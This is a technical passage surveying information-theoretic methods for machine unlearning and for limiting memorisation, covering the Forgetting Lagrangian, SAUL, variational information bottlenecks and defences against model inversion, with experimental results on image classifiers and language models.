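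Matching a model retrained without the forget set is a better standard than revealing nothing about that set, because some facts about it can be guessed without seeing it. If the training data are photographs of faces, anyone can guess that the forgotten faces have two eyes. Leakage is therefore only what the weights reveal about the forget set beyond what the retain set already reveals. With the retain set held fixed, this is the conditional leakage I(W;D_p|D_u) from the privacy funnel, which assumes an attacker who may already have all the training data except the forgotten records.

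### The Forgetting Lagrangian

A procedure that always returns the same weights would satisfy this definition too, so Golatkar and colleagues minimise a penalised sum, the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E[L(S(w),D_r)] + β·KL(P(S(w)|D) ‖ P(S₀(w)|D_r)).

The first term is the expected loss of the scrubbed weights on the retain set. The second is β times their divergence from the reference, in nats.

The KL term also limits what an attacker can find out. Suppose the attacker computes a readout V from the scrubbed weights by any method, and let Y be any attribute of the forget set, such as one person's identity. Hold the retain set fixed and treat the forget set as random. By the data-processing inequality,

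I(Y;V) ≤ I(D_f;V).

Let R be the distribution of the same readout when the attacker applies it to the reference model. R does not depend on D_f, so it can replace the fixed prior in Achille and Soatto's penalty. As with that prior, the average of KL(P(V|D_f)‖R) over possible forget sets is at least I(D_f;V). Applying the same function to two sets of random weights cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the weights is an upper bound on the divergence between the readouts, whatever the attacker computes.

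If the divergence is zero, no attack can do better than chance at telling whether the model trained on the forgotten records. The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it covers only the records somebody has asked to remove, and it limits an average instead of every possible output. But the developer can train the model in the usual way and scrub it afterwards. Scrubbing does not affect copies of the original weights that people have already downloaded.

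### Moving the weights and adding noise

Neither distribution in the KL term has a formula, because each depends on a long and random training run. Golatkar and colleagues compare pairs of models that share a random seed, meaning the same starting weights and the same order of examples. They prove that the divergence between paired models, averaged over seeds, is at least as large as the KL term. Intuitively, an observer who knows the seed can distinguish the two kinds of model at least as well as one who does not.

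With a fixed seed, training on D gives one set of weights w and training on D_r gives another, w′. Suppose scrubbing applies some deterministic adjustment h to w and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and the reference adds the same noise to w′. Then the KL term is at most

½ · average over seeds of (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′).

If every weight gets the same amount of noise, each seed contributes d²/(2σ²), the formula Harutyunyan uses for a single record. The developer can lower the bound by moving the weights closer to w′, adding more noise in the directions where they still differ, or both.

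When the loss is quadratic, one step of Newton's method moves the weights exactly to the retrained solution. Let B be the curvature of the retain loss, a matrix of second derivatives. The step is

h(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L(w,D_r).

A model with a single weight w that minimises ½Σ(w − x)² over ten numbers learns their mean. Suppose the mean is 5 and the owner of one number, 14, wants it removed. The other nine add up to 36, so retraining on them would give their mean, w = 4. At w = 5, the loss on those nine has gradient 9 × 5 − 36 = 9 and curvature 9, so a Newton step also moves w to 5 − 9/9 = 4.

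The developer can remove the forgotten number without using the other nine. At the end of training the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the gradient on the retain set is −(5 − 14) = 9, the negative of the gradient on the forgotten number. The curvature of the retain loss is the full curvature, 10, minus the 1 that the forgotten number contributes. A hospital that saved the curvature when training ended could therefore scrub a patient's record from the model without using other patients' records.

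The step is exact only if training has converged. For a model whose training stopped earlier, Golatkar and colleagues derive a longer formula that in effect runs training backwards to the starting weights and then forwards again on the retain set alone.

Real networks break these assumptions, so some error remains after the step and noise has to cover it. Consider one weight with curvature B, a typical remaining error σ_h and noise of variance v. The noise raises the expected retain loss by ½Bv, and the KL term costs βσ_h²/(2v). The sum is smallest at

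v = σ_h·√(β/B).

A weight whose curvature is 10,000 times larger gets noise with a variance 100 times smaller. The noise therefore most strongly changes the weights that matter little to the retain set, including those that mattered mainly for the forgotten records.

The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a deep network. Golatkar and colleagues substitute the Fisher information matrix and keep only its diagonal, one number per weight. They found this too crude for the Newton step but good enough to set the noise for each weight, so for deep networks they drop the step and only add noise. They also found that the method worked better when the noise depended more steeply on the Fisher information than the theory prescribes. In a second method, which they call variational, they learn each weight's noise level by training, much as Achille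 and Soatto did.

Without the Newton step, the method works only if w and w′ are already close. Golatkar and colleagues therefore pretrained each network on a separate dataset and trained it only briefly on the data from which they would later remove some images. Their guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

### A hundred faces, or a whole class

They tested scrubbing on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities, with a small convolutional network pretrained on similar images. In one experiment the network had to forget 100 images of a class, and in the other the entire class. The results for 100 images show how far scrubbing fell from retraining:

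| Model | Lacuna-10 test error | Lacuna-10 error on forgotten images | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 error on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 0% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Retrained without the images | 10.3% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 10.2% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Fisher noise | 14.5% | 8.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Variational noise | 13.7% | 8.0% | 20.9% | 6.3% |

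The retrained model misclassified only 15.3% of the forgotten faces, because its training data still included other photographs of the same person. An unlearned model should match that figure, since a model that got every forgotten face wrong would behave differently from one that had never seen them. Fine-tuning the original model on the retain set did not change its results on the forgotten images. Scrubbing came closer to the retrained model but raised test error by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points, and the scrubbed networks began to misclassify 5% to 9% of the retained images.

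When the network had to forget an entire class, simple methods did very well on these measures. Fine-tuning with the sign of the gradient reversed on the forgotten images gave 100% error on the class and a test error of 18.4% on Lacuna-10, both identical to retraining. Golatkar and colleagues then trained each model on the forgotten images again and counted the passes through the data until its loss fell below a set level. The models from the simple methods, including the reversed-gradient one, relearned the class quickly, so their weights must have kept much of what they had learned about it. The scrubbed models took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed.

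Another simple method assigns random labels to the forgotten images and keeps training. The resulting model was almost uniformly unsure about them, whereas a retrained model's confidence varied from image to image. An attacker could use this unnatural pattern to identify the forgotten images. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after cases where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

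### What 43 bits per image certifies

Unlike the simple methods, scrubbing comes with a bound on the remaining information. With variational noise, the bound is 3,000 nats for the 100 Lacuna-10 images, or about 43 bits per image, and 21,600 nats for CIFAR-10, or about 312 bits per image. With Fisher noise, the bounds are 48 bits per image for Lacuna-10 and 482 for CIFAR-10.

These limits are very loose. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, and whether an image was in the training set carries at most one, while 43 bits are enough to single out one image among almost nine trillion. The bound does rule out the Lacuna-10 weights holding all 100 faces in full, since an uncompressed image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits. However, the CIFAR-10 total is about 31,000 bits, enough for a perfect copy of one image if the weights keep nothing about the other 99.

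The bound is large because it sums a contribution from every weight. If each of a million weights differs from the retrained model's by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, each contributes 0.005 nats, for a total of 5,000 nats. The bound also assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the training procedure and unlimited computing power. Golatkar and colleagues call this assumption a drawback and suggest studying realistic readouts instead.

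In a small logistic regression, where training 100 times allowed direct estimates of the distributions, scrubbing left a KL divergence of less than one nat between scrubbed and retrained models. By Pinsker's inequality, an attacker who has to say whether a model was scrubbed or retrained, with even odds beforehand, is then right at most 85% of the time. At 3,000 nats, the inequality does not limit the attacker's accuracy.

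Two practical problems further weaken the figures for deep networks. The theorem needs an average over seeds, but Golatkar and colleagues computed the bound from a single seed. They also had to train the reference model from scratch to obtain w′, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. A developer could run that check on a few trial deletions but not on every request.

### The same objective as a bound on test loss

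Later researchers kept the comparison with retraining and looked for better justified or cheaper objectives. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, connected the Forgetting Lagrangian to PAC-Bayes theory. Their bound takes the distribution of the reference model as its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

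expected test loss ≤ Forgetting Lagrangian + β·ln(ξ/δ).

The KL penalty therefore also helps the unlearned model generalise. The constant ξ depends on how far test loss can exceed retain loss under the reference model. Jose and Simeone do not compute ξ, so the result justifies the objective but does not give a number for any particular network.

They give the same treatment to variational unlearning, a Bayesian method that seems at first to have little in common with scrubbing. In Bayesian inference, the distribution of the weights after seeing all the data is proportional to their distribution given the retain set times the probability they give to the forget set:

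P(w|D) ∝ P(w|D_r)·P(D_f|w).

Solving for P(w|D_r) and substituting it into the KL divergence of any distribution q gives

KL(q‖P(W|D_r)) = KL(q‖P(W|D)) + E_q[ln P(D_f|W)] + a constant.

The left side of the identity is the distance from the retrained model, which the developer doesn't have. The right side needs only the original model and the forget set. The developer minimises it by lowering the probability that the weights give to the forgotten data while keeping q close to the original distribution. It reaches its minimum exactly when q is the retrained distribution. The identity assumes that training produces the full Bayesian distribution over weights, which large networks only approximate.

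Some objectives with similar names do something else. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, minimise

−I(W;Y_r) + β·I(W;X_r),

where X_r and Y_r are the inputs and labels of the retain set. This is an ordinary bottleneck on the data that stay. Neither term measures information about the forget set, and the removal itself comes from a separate step, such as an update based on influence functions.

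### An audit that does not need a retrained model

An outsider cannot check any of these comparisons with a retrained model. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, point out that a developer who can choose fresh randomness at each check could produce outputs that pass without deleting anything. They propose a test that uses only the released model and the original data. A fair coin Z decides where an input comes from: either the retain set alone, or the full mixture of retain and forget sets. The auditor sees the model's output S′ on that input and tries to infer Z. The training objective is

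minimise task cost + β·I(S′;Z),

or, with an explicit limit, minimise the task cost subject to I(S′;Z) ≤ τ.

Xu and Strohmer present this as a generalisation of rate-distortion theory in which the output has to lose information only about Z, not about the whole source. The same objective applies when Z is an attribute, such as a patient's sex.

A small I(S′;Z) implies that most outputs barely change the auditor's opinion. If it is at most μ nats, the probability that an output moves the log-odds on Z by more than ε is at most

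√(2μ) / tanh(ε/2).

At μ = 0.001, at least 78% of outputs shift even odds to no further than 2 to 3 or 3 to 2. Xu and Strohmer also bound how far the model's outputs can be from those of a retrained model. The bound consists of the excess loss of the two models on the retain data, a term proportional to the square root of I(S′;Z), and the difference between the retrained model's behavior on the retain set and on the full data. An auditor cannot measure this difference without retraining.

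I(S′;Z) is an average over outputs, so it can be small even when the leak is serious, if the forget set is small. Suppose the forget set makes up 1% of the data, and the model gives one special output on every forgotten record and never otherwise. Anyone who queried the model with a forgotten record could tell that it had been forgotten. Yet the auditor would see the special output in only one of every 200 trials, and I(S′;Z) would be 0.005 bits. This model would fail Xu and Strohmer's strictest definition, which limits the odds after every output, but developers can train only on the average version. Since S′ is an output, neither version limits what someone could learn by reading the weights directly.

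### Compressing the representation

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) leaves the network's weights unchanged. It inserts a small trainable map between the penultimate layer, which represents an image as a list of numbers, and the last layer, which predicts the class from that list. The map turns the original representation Z (unrelated to the auditor's coin) into a new one, Z′. It should lose nothing about retained images, so that I(Z′;Z|X_r) = 0, and reveal nothing about forgotten ones, so that I(Z′;X_f) = 0.

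Neither quantity can be computed, so the objective uses an upper bound on each. With Gaussian noise of unit variance in each representation, the KL divergences in these bounds reduce to half the squared distance between two points. The retain term is then the average squared distance between a retained image's old and new representations. The forget term is the average squared distance between a forgotten image's new representation and the old representations of images drawn from the whole dataset. Minimising the forget term moves each forgotten image's representation towards the mean of those old representations. The full objective is the retain term plus β times the forget term, with β set to 0.001.

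A second version works without the retain set. In a fully trained classifier, the images of each class tend to cluster around the last layer's weights for that class, so those weights can replace the missing images.

On Tiny ImageNet, the largest of their three datasets, Almudévar and Ortega removed ten classes. The model then classified 0.6% of test images from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes was 58.7%, compared with 59.7% for a retrained model. The procedure ran 233 times faster than retraining. Without the retain set it ran 757 times faster, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 51.6%. An exact method, which trains separate models on separate shards of the data so that a deletion affects only some of them, removed the classes completely and reached 50.2% on the others.

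The method did worse when it had to forget a random tenth of the training images, which is closer to a series of deletion requests from individuals. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference attack was right 58.0% of the time against the original model, 57.7% after representation unlearning and 54.2% after retraining. Retraining doesn't bring the figure down to 50% because the forgotten images still resemble the retained ones. On CIFAR-100, the attack was slightly more accurate after unlearning (70.9%) than before (70.5%). Tiny ImageNet was the only dataset where unlearning removed more than half of the gap in attack accuracy between the original and retrained models.

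Anyone who has the weights can skip the inserted map and read the old representation. Almudévar and Ortega say that their method protects only against black-box attackers. They suggest applying the same objective to the whole network, which would remove information from the weights but require much more computation.

### Thresholds on the forget loss

Most recent unlearning methods for language models involve no information measure. They raise the model's loss on the forget set and hold it down on the retain set, with a fixed weight between the two. The right weight changes with the dataset, the model and the size of the forget set, and too large a weight damages the model. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, replace the weight with a threshold:

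minimise L(w,D_r) subject to L(w,D_f) ≥ α.

The method uses an augmented Lagrangian to enforce a minimum forget loss of α. The multiplier rises while the forget loss is below α and falls once the loss exceeds it. When the multiplier reaches zero, training minimizes only the retain loss.

SAUL is also designed to keep the result stable under small changes to the model's weights. At each step it computes the forget loss at the nearby weights where that loss is lowest, so the threshold should still hold after such a change. Choi and colleagues caution that this stability does not imply resistance to clever prompts or to attacks that retrain the model.

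SAUL was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, using a Llama model with about a billion weights. After training on all the fictional authors, the model had to forget 1% of the data. The overlap between its answers on the forget set and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.87 to 0.02. A combined score for knowledge of the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts fell from 81.9 to 72.8. Without its threshold controller, SAUL scored 57.3, mainly because it forgot much more about real authors, who were not in the forget set. The best competing method that forgot as thoroughly scored 67.1.

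On WMDP, a four-way multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, SAUL reduced a model's accuracy from 63.7% to 26.8% in biology and from 44.0% to 25.1% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 54.2%, about the same as the best rival.

### Why a high loss can still leak

A high forget loss is a sensible target if the aim is to make a model unhelpful about weapons. For privacy it can be the wrong one, as the Bayesian identity shows. Suppose the developer multiplies the term ln P(D_f|W) by a factor κ. The best distribution is then proportional to

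P(w|D_r)·P(D_f|w)^(1−κ).

At κ = 0 the rule gives the original model, and at κ = 1 it gives the retrained one. When κ is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so the rule favours weights that predict the forgotten data poorly. Choosing such weights requires information about those data.

For example, suppose the forgotten record is a yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally likely. Suppose also that the retain set leaves two candidate models equally plausible, one that gives "yes" a probability of 90% and one that gives "no" a probability of 90%. If the true answer is "yes", original training picks the first model 90% of the time, retraining picks each model half the time, and setting κ = 2 picks the second model 90% of the time.

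| Rule | Average loss on the forgotten answer (nats) | Leakage about the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training (κ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.531 |
| Retraining (κ = 1) | 1.20 | 0 |
| Pushing further (κ = 2) | 2.08 | 0.531 |

The loss rises steadily, while the leakage falls to zero and then returns to where it started, because an attacker who knows the rule can reverse the model's answer. The best threshold is the loss that a retrained model would have, 1.20 nats here, and a developer who sets α without retraining has to guess that value. Choi and colleagues list the choice of threshold as a limitation of their method.

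The SAUL paper's results on MUSE Books, which tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter novels, include a model retrained without the books. The retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about them, presumably because it could guess some answers or had read about the books elsewhere. The original model scored 59.4, and SAUL scored 0.8, far below the retrained model. A separate measure compares how easily an attacker can detect that the books were in the training data, with zero meaning the same as for the retrained model. The original scored −57.5 and SAUL −16.7, so the model had lost almost all its usable knowledge of the books but still showed some of the original evidence that it had trained on them. A rival method scored −2.1 on this measure but kept less of the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

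### Forgetting one kind of fish

A threshold on average loss is also a poor guide when some retained data closely resemble the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognise the 20 groups of five image classes in CIFAR-100. They then remove the images of aquarium fish and try to preserve the network's accuracy on the other four classes in the fish group.

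The method has two stages. The first raises the forget loss as far as it can while an augmented Lagrangian holds the loss on unrelated classes at its original value. This worsens the model's performance on the other fish classes. The second stage restores that performance by following the gradient of the loss on those classes, minus any component that would change the loss on the forget set or the unrelated classes.

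When Cheng and colleagues held only the average forget loss steady in the second stage, accuracy on the forgotten fish rose again. Images that resembled the other fish returned to a loss near zero, while the loss on the rest rose and kept the average steady. Two records with losses of 0 and 6 have the same average as two records with losses of 3, but the model has fully relearned the record with a loss of 0. If the records belonged to patients, a limit on the average could leave a few of them with no protection.

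Cheng and colleagues keep the whole distribution of forget-set losses close to what it was at the end of the first stage. They sort the losses from that point and the current losses, then penalise the squared difference between losses of the same rank. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two lists, and unlike a KL divergence it needs no estimate of a probability density. The final model classified 18.9% of the forgotten training images correctly without the penalty and 0% with it. With the penalty, accuracy on the training images of the other fish was 98.2%. Another method also reached 0% on the forgotten images, but its accuracy on the other fish was only 3.6%.

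The separation was harder on images of celebrities. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.5% on new images of the forgotten kind, and from 89.9% to 75.1% on the closely related images that the model should have kept.

An accuracy of 0% on the aquarium fish is suspicious from a privacy standpoint, because a network guessing at random among 20 groups would place about 5% of them correctly, and one trained on other fish would probably do better. Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible performance on the forget set rather than the performance of a retrained model. They consider this goal right for offensive content, social biases and similar patterns.

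In one experiment, they trained a language model to detect toxic sentences after labelling every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, then made the toxic ones the forget set. Retraining without those sentences might not have corrected the model, because all the remaining sentences about LGBTQ people were still labelled normal. Their method cut the share of toxic training sentences that the model classified as normal from 85.1% to 12.0%. The model still correctly classified 88.9% of the harmless sentences about the same group, down from 97.8%.

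## Bottlenecks on hidden layers and outputs

The map that Almudévar and Ortega insert limits what passes through one layer of a network and leaves the weights unchanged. Achille and colleagues note that most work on the bottleneck in deep learning likewise concerns activations, the numbers a layer produces for a given input, rather than weights. A bottleneck on activations limits I(X;Z), the mutual information between the network's input X and the layer's output Z.

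### The variational information bottleneck

The standard method comes from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. They start from Tishby's problem in its penalised form: maximise I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X), where Y is the label to predict. Neither term is computable for data such as images, so they replace each with a bound that a network can calculate. For one training example, x with label y, the steps are:

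1. An encoder network reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the numbers that make up Z.
2. The method draws a random ε from a standard Gaussian for each number and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a fixed prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives the penalty, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats for each number.
4. A decoder network reads z, but never x, and gives each label a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y.
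5. Backpropagation adjusts both networks to reduce the loss plus β times the penalty.

Averaged over inputs, the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z), for the same reason that a fixed prior gives an upper bound on the information in the weights. I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the decoder's expected log-loss.

If the encoder gives every input a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is zero and the decoder gets no information about the input. For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of ½, the penalty is 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. If the encoder gives half of all inputs a mean of 2 and the other half a mean of −2, always with a standard deviation of ½, the penalty is still 3.34 bits, although Z can reveal only which half the input belongs to, which is at most one bit.

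On MNIST, with 256 numbers in Z and β set to 0.001, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, compared with 1.34% for dropout. The error rose steeply when β exceeded about 0.01, because Z then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The encoder shrank σ towards zero when β was very small, making the network nearly deterministic. Alemi and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new images and more resistance to adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a classifier. They were not aiming for privacy, and their X is an image given to the finished network, so the penalty does not limit what the weights hold about the training images.

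### Mutual-information regularisation against model inversion

An early attempt to get privacy from this design came from Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the kind of input that goes with a given output, such as the face that goes with a name in a face-recognition model. Their objective is

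minimise E[L] + β·I(X;Ŷ),

where Ŷ is the model's prediction. For neural networks they replace I(X;Ŷ) with I(X;Z) for a hidden layer Z. The network computes Ŷ from Z, so the data-processing inequality makes I(X;Z) the larger of the two. They then train with the variational method.

They compared this defence with differentially private training, using an attack that had full access to a network trained on celebrity faces. The two networks had similar accuracy, 80.8% with the information penalty and 81.4% with differential privacy. The faces that the attack reconstructed from the network trained with differential privacy kept many of the target's features, while those from the network trained with the information penalty looked almost completely different from the target.

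Wang, Zhang and Jia attribute the difference to what each method protects. Differential privacy hides the effect of one record, whereas inversion exploits what a model has learned from all the records of a class. Extending the guarantee from one record to all n records in the class multiplies ε by n, which leaves a useful model with almost no guarantee. They conclude that differential privacy cannot stop inversion at reasonable accuracy, but their theorem shows only that the guarantee alone does not ensure protection. A particular differentially private model might still resist the attack.

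The defence has not held up well against later attacks. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (*CALoR*, 2024) tested it on face recognisers pretrained on a large public set of faces. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier recognised the reconstructed face as the right person. One recent attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against the undefended model and 99.8% against the defended one, which was 1.7 percentage points less accurate at its task. On a weaker recogniser pretrained on general images, the defence lowered that attack's success rate only from 85.8% to 81.2%, but it lowered another attack's from 81.4% to 55.8%.

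In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer re-tested it in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* with two ordinary changes to a standard white-box attack: a different loss function and a learning rate ten times as high. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of celebrity photographs.

| Dataset | Model | Standard attack | Best of standard and adapted attacks |
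|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| FaceScrub | Information penalty | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| CelebA | Undefended | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| CelebA | Information penalty | 47.4% | 78.1% |

On FaceScrub the defence still helped a good deal, without reducing accuracy. On CelebA the defended model leaked more faces than the undefended one and was 4.3 points less accurate. These figures depend on the classifier that judges the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to score the same set of images for another model, which was trained to resist adversarial inputs. Their usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces, and one trained to rely on visible features recognised 90.1%.

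The attacker's access matters here too. *From Head to Tail* (2025) reports that a white-box attack succeeded in 100% and 91.8% of attempts against two models with the information penalty, while three query-only attacks succeeded in 6% to 41%. The defence adds random noise to each prediction, which disrupts an attacker who searches by making many queries and comparing the answers. The noise cannot be the only reason for the lower query-only rates, because the same attacks succeeded only 10% to 31% of the time against models with other defences.

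Yu and colleagues propose a simpler bottleneck, which reduces the last hidden layer to a few numbers before the network classifies the input. With 30 numbers, a small-image classifier kept 97.1% accuracy, compared with 98.2% undefended, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.2% to 13.0%. With 100 numbers, accuracy was 98.5% and the attack succeeded 48.2% of the time. With 10, accuracy dropped to 76.2%. A narrow layer doesn't limit how many bits pass through unless its numbers are noisy or rounded, so the only evidence for this defence is attack results.

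Part of its benefit also comes from shrinking the gradients that a white-box attacker follows, because the design passes the few numbers through a function that flattens out at large values. On larger images the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time without that function and 64.8% with it. Smith and colleagues designed their changes to get around shrunken gradients like these, so a better attack may well recover some of the difference.

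### Bottleneck fine-tuning of code models

By 2025 researchers were applying the same penalty to language models, though not always for privacy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, address the problem that a general model being fine-tuned to write code has often memorised much of the fine-tuning set during its original training. They measure this by the model's loss on the 20% of tokens in each example to which it assigns the lowest probability, since a low loss even there suggests that it was already trained on the text. When they removed the most memorised 10% of the examples, a fine-tuned model solved noticeably more problems at the first attempt.

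Instead of deleting data, they attach an encoder to one intermediate layer, such as the 20th, and compress its activations into a noisy Z. For a set of 222,075 examples in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the objective was

fine-tuning loss + 0.1·KL + 0.002·(loss when predicting from Z).

The KL term is the variational bound on I(X;Z), so β is 0.1 in the convention used here.

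On human-written Verilog problems, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 42.6% with a single answer after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.0% with the bottleneck. The share of problems for which all ten of its answers were correct rose from 27.6% to 48.1%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.8%. The bottleneck seems to have improved the model's consistency on problems it could already solve more than it extended the range of problems it could solve.

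It is less clear that the penalty works by compressing the layer. The objective penalises each nat in Z by 0.1 and rewards each nat of better prediction from Z by only 0.002. If the main fine-tuning loss bypasses Z, as the formula suggests, the encoder could do best by putting nothing into Z, which would leave the layer unrestricted. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the layer's activations for the most and least memorised examples were less than half as far apart as after ordinary fine-tuning. They ran no extraction or membership attack on the resulting models, so a hospital could not infer from the Verilog scores that a model fine-tuned this way would reveal fewer names.

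### A bottleneck after a frozen language model

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, November 2026) aims to limit the reproduction of training text. The method freezes all the weights of a trained language model and inserts a new block just before the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into probabilities for the next token. The block adds 251 million or 226 million weights to the Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models used, which have about eight billion each.

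The block receives one vector of activations for each token in the text so far. It gives each vector a mean, a variance and a weight, and can drop a token by giving it a weight near zero. Training minimises the usual language loss plus 0.001 times each of two KL penalties, one on the noisy vectors and one on the weights. The training data are worked solutions to reasoning problems, so the block never learns which books to suppress, and any reduction in copying has to come from general compression.

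To measure copying, El Zein and colleagues cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens. They compute the probability that the model, given the first part of a stretch, continues with exactly the remaining tokens. The table shows the number of stretches for which this probability is at least 0.1%. It includes a control in which they insert an ordinary layer at the same place and train it on the same data without the penalties.

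| Book | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary layer | Llama: bottleneck | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary layer | Qwen: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 | 32 | 18 | 11 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 | 94 | 64 | 14 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 | 103 | 67 | 42 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 | 600 | 260 | 122 |

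The control, an ordinary layer without the penalties, removed two thirds of the extractable stretches of *Animal Farm* from Llama, presumably because any change to the final activations disturbs a memorised sequence. The bottleneck removed most of the rest. Its advantage over the control was much smaller for some other books. *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* had 262 extractable stretches with no added layer, 129 with the control and 126 with the bottleneck, so the penalties added almost nothing. Longer prompts recovered more text. The bottleneck left 18 extractable stretches of *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* with 60-token prompts and 163 with 80-token prompts, although the longer prompt also leaves fewer tokens for the model to get right.

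Qwen lost little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 49.7 to 49.5. Llama's score fell from 64.0 to 59.8, but it also fell to 60.0 with the ordinary layer, so the compression probably did not cause the drop. These scores are a rough guide, because the original Llama scored only 25.8 on a corrected version of MMLU, which suggests that details of the test procedure affected the results more than the bottleneck did. The extra block slowed Llama down by 9.7%.

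When the trained model runs, the block uses each mean directly and adds no noise. This removes the limit in bits, just as publishing the means of noisy weights would, so the evidence for the method is the extraction counts.

### What remains in the weights

Someone with the weights can bypass this block as easily as Almudévar and Ortega's map. Deleting it from the modified Llama and reconnecting the original output layer restores the original model, from which all 1,506 stretches of *Animal Farm* can be extracted. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces extraction but does not remove the text from the model's parameters. Deleting the bottleneck is harder when the network has trained with it from the start, as in the defence against model inversion, because the later layers depend on it. But an attacker with the weights can still read the activations before the bottleneck,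 or train a new output layer on them.

I(X;Ŷ) is also the wrong quantity to limit when the goal is to protect training data. If a model ignores its input and always prints the same training patient's record, its output does not vary with the input once the weights are fixed, so I(X;Ŷ) is zero. The model would incur no penalty, even though every user would see the patient's record. In practice the task loss rules out so extreme a case, but the information term alone would not.

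Limiting the information in the weights does have consequences for the activations, which Achille and Soatto set out in a bound. Take a single layer that multiplies its input X by noisy weights to produce Z, with the same noise level α on every weight. Assume that the components of X are uncorrelated and not too heavy-tailed, and that Z is roughly Gaussian. Then

g(α) ≤ [I(X;Z) + TC(Z)] / dim(Z) ≤ g(α) + c, where g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)).

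Here dim(Z) is the number of outputs, and TC(Z), the total correlation, measures how strongly the outputs depend on one another. TC(Z) is never negative, so the upper limit also holds for I(X;Z) by itself. The constant c is at most 1 and shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

For small α, g(α) is almost exactly −½ ln α, the amount the penalty on the weights adds for one weight. At α = 0.01, the limit for each output is about 2.3 nats plus c. At α = 1, g falls to 0.23 nats. So a developer who penalises information in the weights also reduces what each layer transmits about an input.

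For a network of several layers the bound becomes

I(X;Z_L) ≤ min over layers k of dim(Z_k)·[g(α_k) + 1].

This version can be very loose. The added 1 keeps it at or above one nat per output of the narrowest layer, so if that layer has 256 outputs, it allows at least 256 nats, while a label with ten values needs 2.3 nats.

The minimum in this formula is also why the implication does not hold in reverse. One very noisy layer is enough to make I(X;Z_L) small, however much information the weights of the other layers hold. El Zein and colleagues' design is like this, with a single restrictive block after eight billion unrestricted weights. A simpler counterexample is a network that stores a full copy of its training data in weights that never affect the output. Its activations reveal nothing about the copy, but anyone who reads the weight file can recover all of it.

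Achille and colleagues later derived a similar result for ordinary networks without noise. They define the effective information in the activations as the information that would remain if the weights were perturbed by as much as the loss tolerates. Lower Fisher information in the weights then implies less effective information in the activations, "but not vice-versa". They add that the weights may still contain information about irrelevant details that the network itself cannot access. This does no harm for their purpose, which is to study how the network behaves on new inputs. For privacy, it is harmless only as long as the attacker can run the network but not read its weights.

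### Services that keep their weights private

A limit on outputs can therefore be enough for a hosted service, where users send queries and never receive the weights. The limit applies to I(D;V), where V is the full set of answers an attacker collects. By the chain rule, I(D;V) is at most the sum of the information each answer can carry. A service that returns one of ten diagnoses releases at most about 3.3 bits per query, so a thousand queries yield at most about 3,300 bits about the training data, no matter what the weights hold. Wang, Zhang and Jia describe returning only the label as a trivial defence against query attacks on networks, though this withholds the confidence score that a doctor might want. For a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs, a cap based on answer size is too large to help, and the operator has to rely on noise at inference or on extraction tests like those with the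 books.

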